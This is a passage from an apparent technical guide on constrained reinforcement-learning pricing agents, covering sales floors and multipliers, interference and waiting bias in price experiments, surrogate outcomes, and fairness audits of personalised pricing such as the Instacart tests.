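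In simulations based on real data, the algorithm's average loss per customer, compared with the best policy, shrank as the number of customers grew. The algorithm can still miss the floor while λ is rising. Because the floor is a ratio to views, the algorithm can also meet it while losing visitors, and per-visitor rewards have the same problem.

DiDi's coupon agent uses reinforcement learning to set the multiplier λ. At each step, the agent scales λ up or down, between a fixed minimum and maximum, and a formula then uses λ to pick the coupon for each ride request. In three simulated markets where rivals changed their fares, the agent's spending missed its target by 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points of ride value. The better of two methods that kept λ fixed missed by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

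Lyft's planner sorts riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they have ridden and how much they have spent, then decides how often each group should get a coupon. It can apply six kinds of limit at once, including limits on the total budget, spending on each group and how often customers see an offer. It also calculates a shadow price for each limit, which shows a manager which limits reduce the plan's results the most. The shadow price is zero if the limit isn't affecting the plan.

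Ramachandiran and colleagues estimate from 16 weeks of held-back records that the plan would raise customer lifetime value by 19 per cent over past practice, and by 8 per cent over a plan that looks only one week ahead. They have not tested it on customers. The discount factor is 0.9 a week, so a reward two months away counts for less than half as much as one today, which is a short horizon for measuring lifetime value.

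### Hard limits, averages and penalties

A hard limit applies to every price, whereas an average constraint can hold even when individual days break it. The shop that swings between $30 and $22.50 sells 40 units one day and 55 the next. Its average of 47.5 meets the floor of 46, but it falls short every other day and makes about $744 a day instead of $782. Averages can also hide a product or region that is doing badly behind one that is doing well. Setting a separate floor for each week and product group reduces both problems, but small groups have noisier sales, so λ will change in response to random variation.

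Instead of the constraint, a team could add a fixed bonus to the reward for each sale, which is the same as a penalty for each lost sale. A $6 bonus has the same effect as the floor of 46 until demand changes, for example by falling to 90 − 2p.

| | Before: price, units, profit | After: price, units, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | $30.00, 40, $800 | $27.50, 35, $612.50 |
| $6 bonus per sale | $27.00, 46, $782 | $24.50, 41, $594.50 |
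| Floor of 46 units | $27.00, 46, $782 | $22.00, 46, $552 |

The bonus lets volume fall but still gives up only $18 of profit. The floor keeps volume at 46 but now gives up about $60, because λ has risen to 11. A bonus therefore suits a manager who knows what a sale is worth, and a floor suits one who has promised a supplier a certain volume. Limiting λ, as DiDi's agent does, is a reasonable compromise. When λ reaches its limit, the floor costs more than planned, and a person should decide whether to keep it.

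### Evidence from live systems

Hard limits are well established in live pricing. Walmart's 2018 system limited margins, prices and daily changes, and the Tmall agents worked within price bounds. Both raised revenue in field tests. Neither company compared the same agent with and without its limits, so the tests show that a limited agent can still raise revenue, but not how much harm the limits prevented.

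There is less live evidence for multipliers, and most of it concerns budgets. The closest case is the Taobao Deals coupon agent, which brought users back more often than the company's existing method at almost the same cost. Zalando's regular weekly system uses multipliers to meet targets for revenue or discount depth in each country, but it combines a forecast with an optimiser rather than using reinforcement learning. *LangBP* (2026) reports a seven-day live test on an e-commerce advertising platform, where a constrained agent set bids and prices for advertisers who had specified a budget and a target return. Compared with the existing system, advertising value was 3.3 per cent higher and the platform's measure of target achievement was 1.8 percentage points higher. However, the agent was setting prices for advertisers, who may react quite differently from shoppers.

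Stradi and colleagues tested a floor on sales to consumers only in simulations. *Constrained Pricing in Choice-based Revenue Management* (2025), which studies limits on the prices themselves, also relies on numerical experiments. A company that wants a sales floor should therefore also keep hard price bounds in place while the multiplier settles. With bounds of $25 and $30, even the example shop with the badly chosen step would never make less than $750 a day.

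## Running live price experiments that measure the true effect

A live experiment randomly splits customers, products, places or periods into a treated group, which gets the new price, and a control group, which keeps the old one. A holiday or a rival's closure then affects both groups about equally, so the difference in sales measures the effect of the price without the confounding that makes past sales records misleading. This works only if the price in one group doesn't affect sales in the other, which isn't the case when customers compare prices or wait for a better one.

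### What to randomise

| Unit | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Plentiful stock, such as digital subscriptions; personal coupons | Customers learn that others pay less; if stock is short, the groups compete for it |
| Products | Large catalogues whose products don't replace each other | Buyers switch to the cheaper group |
| Places, or groups of similar products | Local services; close substitutes | Few units, so the estimate is imprecise |
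| Periods (a switchback test) | A single product; a market where everyone shares the same supply, such as ride-hailing | Buyers wait for the cheap period |

Randomising customers usually gives the most precise estimate, but many sellers avoid it. Johari, Page and Weintraub explain in *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) that companies prefer to offer every customer the same price for the same product. The law can also rule out customer-level tests, as it did for the Tmall team. Coupons are easier to randomise because the list price stays the same for everyone.

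Avoiding customer-level tests makes the results less precise. Suppose 100,000 people visit 1,000 products during a test, 100 for each product, and a fifth of them buy. If the seller randomises the visitors, it can measure the change in sales to within about 2.5 per cent either way. If it randomises the products, and their normal sales rates typically differ from the average by half, the margin of error grows to nearly 7 per cent. The seller would need about seven times as many products to match the precision of the visitor-level test. Comparing each product with its own earlier sales recovers much of the lost precision, because a product that sold well before the test usually sells well during it.

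Experiments that vary the price over time have even fewer observations. A shop that picks one of two prices each day for eight weeks has 56. If daily sales vary by 20 per cent for other reasons, the margin of error on the difference in sales between the two prices is about 10 per cent.

### Buyers who switch to the control group

Suppose a booking site has two equal groups of listings, and each normally gets 100 bookings. The site raises prices by 10 per cent in one group, which then loses 20 bookings. Eight of those customers book nothing, and the other 12 book a cheaper listing in the control group. Counting the old price as 1, revenue looks like this:

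| | Bookings | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 80 | 88 |
| Control group | 112 | 112 |
| All prices raised, per group | 92 | 101.2 |
| No prices raised, per group | 100 | 100 |

The test shows revenue 21 per cent lower at the higher price. But if the site raised every price, the 12 customers would have no cheaper listing to switch to. Assuming they would still book, revenue would rise by about 1 per cent. The test counts each switching customer twice, as a loss to the treated group and a gain to the control group. When one group's treatment affects the other group in this way, it is called interference.

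A test of a price cut goes wrong in the same way. If each group starts with 100 bookings at a price of 1, and a 10% cut gains the treated group 20 bookings, 12 of them from the control group, the treated group earns 108 and the control group 88. The cut appears to raise revenue, but cutting every price by 10% would add only 8 bookings per group and lower each group's revenue from 100 to about 97.

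As long as customers treat the two groups as substitutes, the standard comparison makes a price rise look worse than it is and a price cut look better. Johari and colleagues prove that the average estimate can have the wrong sign only when a rise would really increase profit. So if a test shows that a rise increases profit by more than chance would explain, it probably does, but a result that favours lower prices is more doubtful.

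A pricing agent that tries prices on separate products and follows whichever earns more is making the same comparison every day, so it would settle below the most profitable price. In numerical examples by Johari and colleagues, a company that kept following standard tests made over 4 per cent less profit than it could have, even where supply and demand were fairly balanced. In very unbalanced markets, the shortfall was 20 to 40 per cent.

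### Could this happen on Airbnb?

For a small price change and two equal groups, the test points the wrong way when

0 ≤ p/(p − c) + e ≤ 2x

Here p is the price, c is the cost of a unit and e is the price elasticity if all prices change together. The cross-price elasticity, x, is the percentage rise in the control group's sales when the treated group's price rises by one per cent. The middle expression is positive when raising the price would increase profit. The right-hand side measures the interference. In the booking example, e is −0.8, x is 1.2, and c is 0 because the site is maximising revenue. The middle expression is therefore 0.2, far below the 2.4 on the right-hand side.

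Johari and colleagues applied the condition to published estimates of costs and elasticities for Airbnb listings in ten American cities. For economy listings in Boston, the estimated cost is $81.40 and the elasticity is −2.33, which implies a best price of about $143 if the elasticity stays constant. A test would give the wrong sign if x were above 0.17 at a price of $130, or above 0.76 at $110. Johari and colleagues expect x to be about as large as the ordinary elasticity, so around 2, and they find wrong signs plausible in every market they examined.

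They had no data on x or on actual prices, so the calibration shows that the error could easily happen, not that it has happened in any particular test. Some of these errors would do little damage. A small change close to the best price hardly affects profit, and a company that ignores statistically insignificant results would often leave the price alone. But a larger sample doesn't remove the bias, and it makes a wrong result more likely to look significant.

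### Measuring and reducing interference

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured the problem on Airbnb by running two kinds of experiment at once. They formed clusters of listings that people tended to view in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned each listing separately to treatment or control. In the rest, they assigned whole clusters, so most close substitutes were in the same group. The treatment raised the fee guests paid to book with long-standing hosts, and the control lowered it.

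The listing-by-listing test found a significant loss of bookings. Holtz and colleagues compared it with the clustered test and attributed 32.6 per cent of the estimated loss to interference. This is a minimum, because guests could still switch between clusters. A second experiment tested an algorithm that suggested higher prices to hosts, and the estimated share was 54 per cent. That result could have been due to chance, partly because hosts could ignore the suggestions.

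Other estimates of the bias are larger. Earlier research that Holtz and colleagues review found effects overstated by up to 100 per cent, and Columbia Business School describes a theoretical model in which the bias reaches 230 per cent. The fee experiment is better evidence for pricing than either because it changed what real guests paid. However, it covers only one platform and one kind of fee.

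Assigning whole clusters is the most direct remedy, but it leaves fewer independent units. In simulations built on Airbnb listings, *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) found that clustering cut the bias by as much as 62 per cent. But clustering also made the estimates so noisy that a test might miss any effect the company cared about.

The amount of stock also affects the choice of design. If there are many listings for few customers, the listings compete hard and a product-level test is badly biased. If stock is short, customers compete for it, and a customer-level test has the larger bias because buyers at the lower price take stock that the others would have bought. With unlimited stock, a customer-level test has no bias of this kind. In the model that Johari and colleagues analyse, treating a smaller share of products doesn't reduce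 the bias of a product-level test.

They also propose a correction for product tests that split the products equally. In the booking example, the control group gained 12 bookings compared with the period before the test. By symmetry, raising the control group's prices as well would send about 12 bookings back to the treated group. The apparent effect on bookings is 80 − 112 = −32. Adding 12 twice gives the true effect, −8.

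The correction is a useful check in a quiet month, when the market is stable, but a poor one in December. If a holiday had lifted all bookings by 5 per cent during the test, the groups would have recorded 84 and 117.6 bookings, and the correction would have attributed a gain of 1.6 bookings to the higher price.

### Customers who wait for the low price

A switchback test changes the price for everyone at once, so customers can't switch to a cheaper group, but they can wait for a lower price. *Switchback Price Experiments with Forward-Looking Demand* (Wu, Johari and colleagues, 2024) studies buyers who know how often the discount comes and decide whether to wait for it.

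Suppose the example shop chooses between $30 and $29 at random each morning, with equal chances. Its customers know this, and they value a benefit tomorrow at 80 per cent of the same benefit today. In the model, a customer buys at the higher price only if the product is worth more to her than that price by at least

γ/(1 − γ) × q × discount

where γ is her patience, here 0.8, and q is the chance of a discount. That comes to $2, so customers who value the product at less than $32 wait.

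| Units sold a day | $30 | $29 |
|---|---|---|
| If the price never changed | 40 | 42 |
| In the test, to customers who arrived that day | 36 | 42 |
| In the test, to everyone | 36 | 48 |

Going by total sales, the shop would conclude that each extra dollar loses 12 sales, when it actually loses two. An agent that fitted a straight line to these figures would cut the price to $21.50, where the shop makes about $656 a day instead of $800. Leaving out the late buyers lowers the estimate to six lost sales per dollar, which is still three times the true figure.

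The shop can't correct this with two prices, however long the test runs. It would see the same 36 and 42 same-day sales if its customers never waited and each extra dollar really lost six sales. It can't tell these two cases apart unless it knows how patient its customers are.

Wu and colleagues show that a third price solves the problem in their model. Suppose the shop charges $30 on half the days, $29 on a quarter and $28 on a quarter, and same-day sales are 34, 40 and 44. Sales fall by four when the price rises from $28 to $29, and by six when it rises from $29 to $30. Waiting accounts for the extra two, because a customer who sees $30 has two lower prices to wait for instead of one. Subtracting those two from the smaller drop gives the true effect of two lost sales per dollar. A similar formula works if the shop records only total sales.

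The corrected estimate is noisier than the two-price estimate based on same-day sales. Wu and colleagues compared the two in simulations of 500 periods with 500 buyers each. For a product modelled on Diet Coke, with patience at 0.8 and price steps of about 82 cents, the typical error was 0.23 for the two-price estimate and 0.12 for the corrected one. The true slope was 0.119, so even the corrected estimate was often wrong by as much as the effect itself. With patience at 0.5, the two-price estimate was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest running short pilots of both designs to find out whether the correction is worth using.

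The method also depends on customers judging the odds of a discount correctly. Price-tracking websites make that possible, and Alibaba's cart experiment suggests that customers learn discount patterns at least a little. If they don't notice the pattern, they won't wait, and the third price only adds noise. The correction also doesn't cover reference prices, which affect even customers who never planned to wait.

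Longer periods make customers less likely to wait for a discount, because someone who arrives early in a high-price week would have to wait days for the next possible one. But the experiment then has fewer periods to compare. A shop that expects customers to wait may do better to randomise prices by region, if it has enough regions.

### Short tests and long effects

An unbiased test of two weeks still measures only two weeks. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities at a workshop. Most of the experts thought that short and long tests rarely disagree about whether a change helps or harms. They named three exceptions:

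- changes to signals of content quality;
- games that push players so hard to spend that revenue rises at first and falls later, as players leave;
- price tests on goods that expire on a fixed date.

Airbnb is the documented case of the last exception. Le and Deng (2023) warn in *The Price is Right* that a short test can show an effect in the opposite direction to the long-term one, because the best price for a night changes as the date approaches. They call this problem lead-day bias and think it probably also affects car rentals, airline tickets, concert passes and ride-hailing.

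A short price test can favour the strategy that earns less overall. Suppose two strategies each have 100 nights to sell. One sells 50 nights in the first month and 20 later, all at $100. The other sells 30 in the first month and 40 later, all at $120. After a month the lower-priced strategy has earned $5,000 and the higher-priced one $3,600, but once all the nights have passed, the totals are $7,000 and $8,400. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last four months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, whereas most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

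The most quoted evidence that short tests are good enough comes from Netflix. Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of experiments. The original paper, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), covers 1,098 treated groups in 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, none of which were price tests.

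The Netflix team used each member's first 14 days to predict her daily average over 63 days:

predicted average = β₀ + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + … + β₁₄Y₁₄

where Y₁ is the outcome on day one, and so on. They learned the weights from earlier data, then compared the average prediction in the treated and control groups.

The 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79 per cent of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so a rule that called every result insignificant would have been right 79 per cent of the time. About 86.5 per cent of the two-week predictions were insignificant, 7.5 points more than the two-month results, so agreement can't have been above 92.5 per cent unless the paper counted it in some other way. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which builds in some agreement.

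The figures for launch decisions are more useful. Of the changes that a company would have launched based on the two-week prediction, 79 per cent also passed the two-month test, and none proved significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65 per cent of all the changes that passed the longer test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can make up for the missed launches by running about 53 per cent more short tests. That makes sense for a platform with a steady supply of small changes, but less sense for a seller deciding on one new pricing policy.

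Evidence from advertising is perhaps closer to pricing, since listeners to a free service give their attention instead of money. Sigerson and colleagues cite an experiment at the music service Pandora in which the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and one year. Early results showed the right direction but badly understated the size of the effect, which a seller needs to know to weigh higher profit now against customers lost later.

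### Early measures that stand in for later ones

The Netflix prediction and the *Boston Globe* team's six-month forecast of subscriber revenue are both surrogates, early measures that stand in for an outcome too slow to wait for. A surrogate gives the right answer if the price affects the later outcome only through the early measures, and if the link between those measures and the outcome is causal and still holds in the new test.

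Prices can easily break the first condition. The example shop's one-month discount made money at first and then lost twice as much. A surrogate based on first-month orders would have made the discount look like a success, because the change in customers' reference price was not yet visible in what they bought. Surveys asking customers what price they expect to pay might have revealed it.

Early and later outcomes can also be linked only because something else affects both. People with more free time may use a service more this week and next year, but a coupon that brings them in this week doesn't give them more free time. The workshop's experts therefore preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary records. Few companies have run enough long experiments for that. A surrogate made of five early measures requires at least five long experiments, and companies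 tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the long experiments they do have mostly cover mild changes.

Even a favourable check may be weak evidence for a surrogate. In the *Boston Globe* comparison, the forecast led to about the same discount policy as actual long-term revenue, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power to detect a difference. Surrogate estimates also tend to have narrow confidence intervals, which leave out the risk that the surrogate itself is wrong.

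A surrogate that worked in past tests can fail once a company starts optimising it. In the workshop's example, a team that wants to raise engagement on day seven sends notifications every seven days. A pricing agent would do something similar much faster. If its reward were orders within 30 days, it could learn to send coupons that expire on day 30, and early orders would no longer predict loyalty as they once did.

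To reduce the risk of a bad choice, Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate what different launch rules would have achieved, and then adopted a new early measure, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). *PROXIMA* (2026) describes a method that scores an existing measure and looks for groups of customers in which it fails. A seller could use such a method to find out, for example, whether early orders predict loyalty among regular customers but not new ones. Neither approach helps if the past tests contain no price changes like the one the seller is planning.

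### A checklist for a price test

Unit of randomisation:

- List what customers would buy instead, and put those products in the same group.
- Compare the control group's sales with its sales before the test. If they rise when the treated group's price rises, suspect interference.
- Calculate the margin of error from the number of units randomised. A test in 20 cities has 20 units, however many orders they produce.

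Test length:

- Cover at least one normal gap between purchases, or the test will miss occasional customers.
- For rooms, tickets and other dated goods, follow each one until its date has passed.
- Keep a few groups on their assigned prices for six months or more, even if the main decision comes sooner.
- Freeze the agent's policy during the test, or record every version. Otherwise the result describes a mixture of policies that may no longer exist.

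Outcomes besides profit:

- Report units sold, the number of visitors and the number of buyers, not just averages per visitor.
- Measure how many of the customers active at the start come back. With return rates near 92 per cent, measuring a difference to within one point takes about 5,700 customers in each group.
- Count complaints, refunds and purchases made just before a price cut.
- Before the test starts, write down the largest loss of returning customers that the extra profit would justify.

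## Checking who pays more

A new price can raise profit and keep total sales steady while one group of customers pays for most of the gain. Averages hide this, so the seller has to compare groups and needs a standard for judging the comparison. Four are common:

- Equal prices: everyone pays the same for the same product.
- Equal access: the same share of every group buys, so the buyers resemble the population.
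- Equal margins: the seller earns the same amount above cost on every sale, so prices differ only where costs do.
- No use of protected traits: the agent never sees facts such as race, sex or religion.

### One product, two groups

Suppose the example shop has two groups of 100 potential customers each. At a price of p dollars, 100 − 2p people in group A buy, and 100 − 4p people in group B do. Each unit still costs the shop $10. Some people in group A would pay nearly $50, but nobody in group B would pay more than $25.

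If the shop charges everyone the same price p, its profit is (p − 10)(200 − 6p), which peaks at $21.67. An agent that can tell the groups apart charges one group $30 and the other $17.50. The last row of the table shows the most profitable prices at which the same share of each group buys. Buyers' gain is again the most they would have paid minus the price.

| | Price for A | Price for B | Buyers in A | Buyers in B | Profit | Gain to A's buyers | Gain to B's buyers |
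|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $21.67 | $21.67 | 57 | 13 | $817 | $803 | $22 |
| Separate prices | $30.00 | $17.50 | 40 | 30 | $1,025 | $400 | $113 |
| Equal access | $31.67 | $15.83 | 37 | 37 | $1,008 | $336 | $168 |

Equal prices and equal access conflict here. When both groups are charged the same price, more than four times as many people buy in group A as in group B. For the same share of each group to buy, the shop has to charge group A exactly twice as much as group B.

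Equal prices give equal margins here only because both groups cost the same to serve. If delivery to group B cost $2 more, equal margins would require charging that group $2 more. At that price, $23.67, only five of its members would buy instead of 13.

*Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Cohen and colleagues that no two of four standards can hold together: equal prices, equal access, equal gains to buyers, and equal average valuations among non-buyers. This can't be true of every market, because a single price would meet all four if two groups had identical demand. Even in the example, non-buyers in both groups have the same average valuation, $10.83, under a single price. But when groups differ in what they will pay, the seller usually has to choose between the standards.

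### The case for and against personalised prices

The example gives opponents of personalised pricing a good argument. Moving from one price to two leaves total sales at 70 units. The seller gains $208 and group B's buyers gain $90, but group A's buyers lose $403. The seller and buyers together are $104 worse off, because some units now go to people who value them less. For example, a member of group B who values the product at $18 gets one, while a member of group A who would have paid $29 goes without.

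On the other hand, group B buys more than twice as much. The result also depends on what the shop would otherwise have done. Separate prices hurt buyers overall when the unit cost is $10, but help them when it is $11. At the higher cost, the best single price that serves both groups earns $748, while a price of $30.50 earns $760 from group A alone, so a shop limited to one price would stop selling to group B. Nobody is worse off with separate prices, because group A still pays $30.50, while group B pays $18 and 28 more people buy.

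It also matters why group A will pay more. Its members may be richer, or they may have no alternative, and the agent can't tell which from sales data alone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, gave examples of the second kind in a draft policy in August 2026. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), they include a delivery company that charges more when it infers from data that a customer can't easily leave home, a hotel that raises its rate for a guest attending a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more when a rider has no rival's app on her phone. An agent rewarded for profit would charge all three customers more, as it would group A.

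### Pricing by proxy

An agent can charge one group more on average without knowing which group a customer belongs to. Suppose it sees only whether a customer lives in the north or the south of a city. In the north live 80 members of group A and 20 of group B, and in the south the numbers are reversed. The agent tries different prices in each district and finds that $30 earns the most in the north and $18.89 in the south.

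| | Average price offered | Average price paid | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $27.78 | $26.89 | 44 |
| Group B | $21.11 | $18.89 | 20 |

The agent earns about half the extra profit that would come from charging each group its own price, and on average it offers group A a price $6.67 higher. It had no data on group membership, so a rule against using protected traits would not have prevented this price gap.

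The proxy does most harm to the 20 members of group B who live in the north. The agent offers them a price of $30, which none of them would pay. Because they don't buy, the average price paid leaves them out, which makes group B look better treated than it is. A check should therefore use the prices the agent offers and count the people who leave without buying.

Deleting the district from the agent's data may not help if other facts reveal the same thing. *FTC Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* (FTC staff, 2025) lists inputs that pricing tools can use, including internet address, device type, browser, language settings, past purchases, mouse movements and whether a shopper sorts products from the lowest price up. A team can test for proxies by training a model to predict the protected trait from the agent's remaining inputs. If the predictions are good, the agent could price by that trait,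 but the team has to compare its offers across groups to find out whether it does.

FTC staff reviewed documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the pricing-software company Revionics. The six had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. Some tools set prices for a group of stores, while others chose promotions for individual shoppers based on their browsing. For example, a pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a special offer because they would probably buy anyway. Several suppliers claimed revenue gains of 2 to 5 per cent.

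This shows that such tools exist and what data they can use, but not how often they cause anyone to pay a higher price. Many of the examples, such as a car dealer that spots first-time buyers, are hypothetical. The revenue gains are the suppliers' own claims, and some suppliers objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) complained that the agency had rushed out findings from only a couple of months of documents. He later became chairman, and TechSpot reported in August 2026 that the FTC had still not released a full report.

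James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the agency has since ordered nine sellers, including Delta, Walmart, Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices. The order requests information and does not allege that any of them broke the law.

### The Instacart tests

The most detailed public audit concerns Instacart, an American grocery-delivery platform. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests that the think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran in September 2025 with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products from the same store into their carts at the same time, and sent in screenshots. Most tests used in-store pickup so that delivery costs would not affect the prices. Of 437 volunteers, 193 supplied records complete enough to analyse.

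Seventy-four per cent of the products appeared at more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and at most 23 per cent. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent. At a Safeway supermarket in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7 per cent difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure compares a family that always gets expensive baskets with one that always gets cheap ones. If Instacart reassigned families at random for each test, much of the gap would cancel out. Each volunteer took part in only one test, so the data can't show whether the same people kept getting the high prices.

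The highest price was sometimes the most common. In Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at the top price of $4.89, and 8 per cent saw it at $3.99. At a Target store in Ohio, by contrast, nearly 63 per cent of shoppers got one of the two lowest basket totals. So the tests raised some people's bills and lowered others', and we can't tell from the screenshots what everyone would have paid without the tests.

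The volunteers also saw different "original" prices next to the same sale price. Everyone at one Safeway in Washington could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. The crossed-out price may change the customer's reference price, so comparing only what people pay would miss this kind of experiment.

### Random prices or personal prices?

Two shoppers can see different prices because the seller is running a random test or because it has used data about them. In a random test, nothing about a customer predicts her price. Groundwork Collaborative checked age, race, sex, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that could easily be due to chance. In one test, prices varied in the same way among 14 volunteers in the same conference room, which ruled out their location as the cause.

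This supports Instacart's account that it assigned customers at random, though it can't exclude a small effect of personal characteristics on price. If basket totals typically differ from the average by 2.5 per cent, comparing two equal halves of 193 shoppers will reliably detect a gap only if it is about 1 per cent or more. For a group making up a tenth of the sample, the gap would have to be at least about 1.7 per cent. The volunteers were also mostly existing supporters of the organisations involved, and comfortable enough with technology to finish the task.

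Instacart denied using personal or demographic data in the price tests, but told Groundwork Collaborative that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts. In New York, Instacart showed a disclaimer on some pages because state law requires one when a company uses personal data to set a price. According to the disclaimer, as reported in Newsmax's *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026), Instacart uses details such as the delivery address to calculate fees, and offers some personalised incentives. A shopper's final bill could therefore depend partly on personal data even if the listed prices were random.

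Instacart stopped the tests soon after the audit appeared. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) dates the announcement to 22 December. Instacart promised in a statement that two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time will see the same prices. Prices can still differ between stores, and personal promotions continue, so an auditor who repeats the test should compare totals after discounts and fees.

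An outsider can separate random from personal prices in three steps.

1. Request prices at the same moment from many accounts with identical histories. Any differences come from random tests or technical noise.
2. Request them again from accounts that differ in one respect, such as the device or past purchases, and look for an average gap between the two kinds of account. With baskets that vary by 2.5 per cent, detecting a 1 per cent gap takes about 100 accounts of each kind.
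3. Repeat both steps some weeks later to find out whether the same accounts keep getting the high prices.

The company can do this far more easily. It can give the agent each customer's data in turn, keeping the product and time the same, and record the prices without showing them to customers.

Ride-hailing is harder to audit from outside because fares depend on the route and change from minute to minute. A neighbourhood can have higher fares because few drivers are nearby, which may be a problem of access but doesn't prove personal pricing. To test for personal pricing, riders would have to request the same trip from the same place at the same time, and their own requests might push up the fare. The pay offered to drivers can also vary, and James reports that the FTC is looking into whether those offers depend on a driver's phone use or on which earlier offers the driver accepted.

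### What fairness costs in profit

A seller can limit the price difference between groups, and a modest limit costs little profit. In the example shop, the agent adjusts both prices to stay within the limit.

| Largest difference allowed | Price for A | Price for B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $30.00 | $17.50 | $1,025 |
| $10 | $28.33 | $18.33 | $1,017 |
| $5 | $25.00 | $20.00 | $950 |
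| $0 | $21.67 | $21.67 | $817 |

Narrowing the difference from $12.50 to $10 costs less than 1 per cent of profit, but removing the last $5 costs $133. The loss grows with the square of the reduction, because small moves away from the best price barely reduce profit.

Another option is to personalise prices only downwards. If the shop keeps $21.67 as its normal price and offers group B a discount to $17.50, it earns $886, $69 more than with one price, and nobody pays more than before. This works only if the normal price doesn't rise. A shop that raises its normal price to $30 and then gives group B $12.50 off is charging fully separate prices again. A person, not the agent, should therefore set the normal price.

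A fairness term in the reward is more flexible but harder to get right. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, used Jain's index, a measure that engineers developed for sharing out network capacity. For n groups with average prices g₁ to gₙ, it is

J = (g₁ + … + gₙ)² / (n × (g₁² + … + gₙ²))

The index is 1 when all groups pay the same, and its minimum for two groups is 0.5. It can be close to 1 even when prices are far apart. Prices of $30 and $17.50 score 0.94, and any pair in which one group pays double scores 0.9.

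Raising every price by the same amount leaves customers worse off but may still improve the plain index. Maestre and colleagues therefore applied the formula to the gap between each group's price and the highest price allowed, so that low, equal prices score best. They rewarded a Q-learning agent for getting close to a target price and a target fairness score, and tested it on four simulated groups of customers.

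| Reward | Fairness score | Revenue | Prices for the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 0.62 | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Price, with a fairness target of 0.75 | 0.76 | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Price, with a fairness target of 0.90 | 0.88 | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 0.99 | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |

Meeting the two targets reduced revenue by 9 and 18 per cent. Few pricing managers would willingly give up 18 per cent, and even at a score of 0.88 one group paid more than three times as much as another, though Maestre and colleagues describe this as keeping a balance between revenue and fairness. The agent rewarded only for fairness earned less than random prices did (1,179). One group of customers became more likely to buy as the price rose, and another ignored the price entirely, so we can infer little about a real shop from these percentages.

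Thibodeau and colleagues tried to change the seller's incentives from outside. They simulated four firms, each charging the same price to two groups of customers. Their fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the share of customers who buy in one group and the share who buy in the other. Firms that ignored fairness scored 0.41 on average. Firms that maximised the product of profit and the fairness score reached 0.76 but earned 13 per cent less profit.

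A simulated government then taxed firms according to their fairness scores and spent the money on subsidies, with about two-thirds going to the group that bought less. When reinforcement learning set the taxes and subsidies, average fairness rose to 0.79, and profit was only 9 per cent below that of firms that ignored fairness. The paper's headline result is a 13.19 per cent improvement in profit multiplied by fairness over the firms that regulated themselves. But one table lists that measure as 0.97 for one of those firms, and another lists it as 0.77. The firm's profit and fairness figures support 0.97, and using it reduces the improvement to about 9 or 10 per cent.

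A worse problem is that the fairness score can rise when a higher price excludes the group it was meant to help. Suppose the example shop charges everyone the same price and its agent maximises profit times fairness. At $19.50, the shop sells to 61 people in group A and 22 in group B, and the product is 481. At $35, it sells to 30 people in group A and nobody in group B. The gap narrows from 39 to 30 points, so the fairness score rises and the product is 525. The agent would therefore choose a price near $35. Thibodeau and colleagues acknowledge that the "fair" price in their simulation was sometimes higher than the profitable one.

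Requiring a minimum share of buyers in each group avoids this, because the agent can't meet the requirement by selling less to everyone. The software can enforce the minimum with a multiplier, as it does for a floor on total sales. Neither simulation shows how real customers would respond, and both assume the seller knows which group each customer belongs to. A seller that doesn't record protected traits would have to estimate the gaps from volunteers or a survey.

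### How customers react to prices they find unfair

Customers dislike price differences even when the prices aren't based on their data. James reports on a Consumer Reports survey of 2,240 American adults in September 2025. Among those who had used Instacart in the past year, 72 per cent did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason, which would rule out random price tests. EMARKETER cites a 2024 poll in which 22 per cent of American adults said they would avoid a business that uses dynamic pricing.

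People often don't do what they tell a pollster, so 22 per cent is probably too high a forecast of lost customers. Anderson and Simester's experiment, in which recent buyers ordered less after seeing a deeper discount, is better evidence because it recorded actual orders. But it studied price cuts over time, and a customer who learns that her neighbour pays less today could react more strongly or hardly at all.

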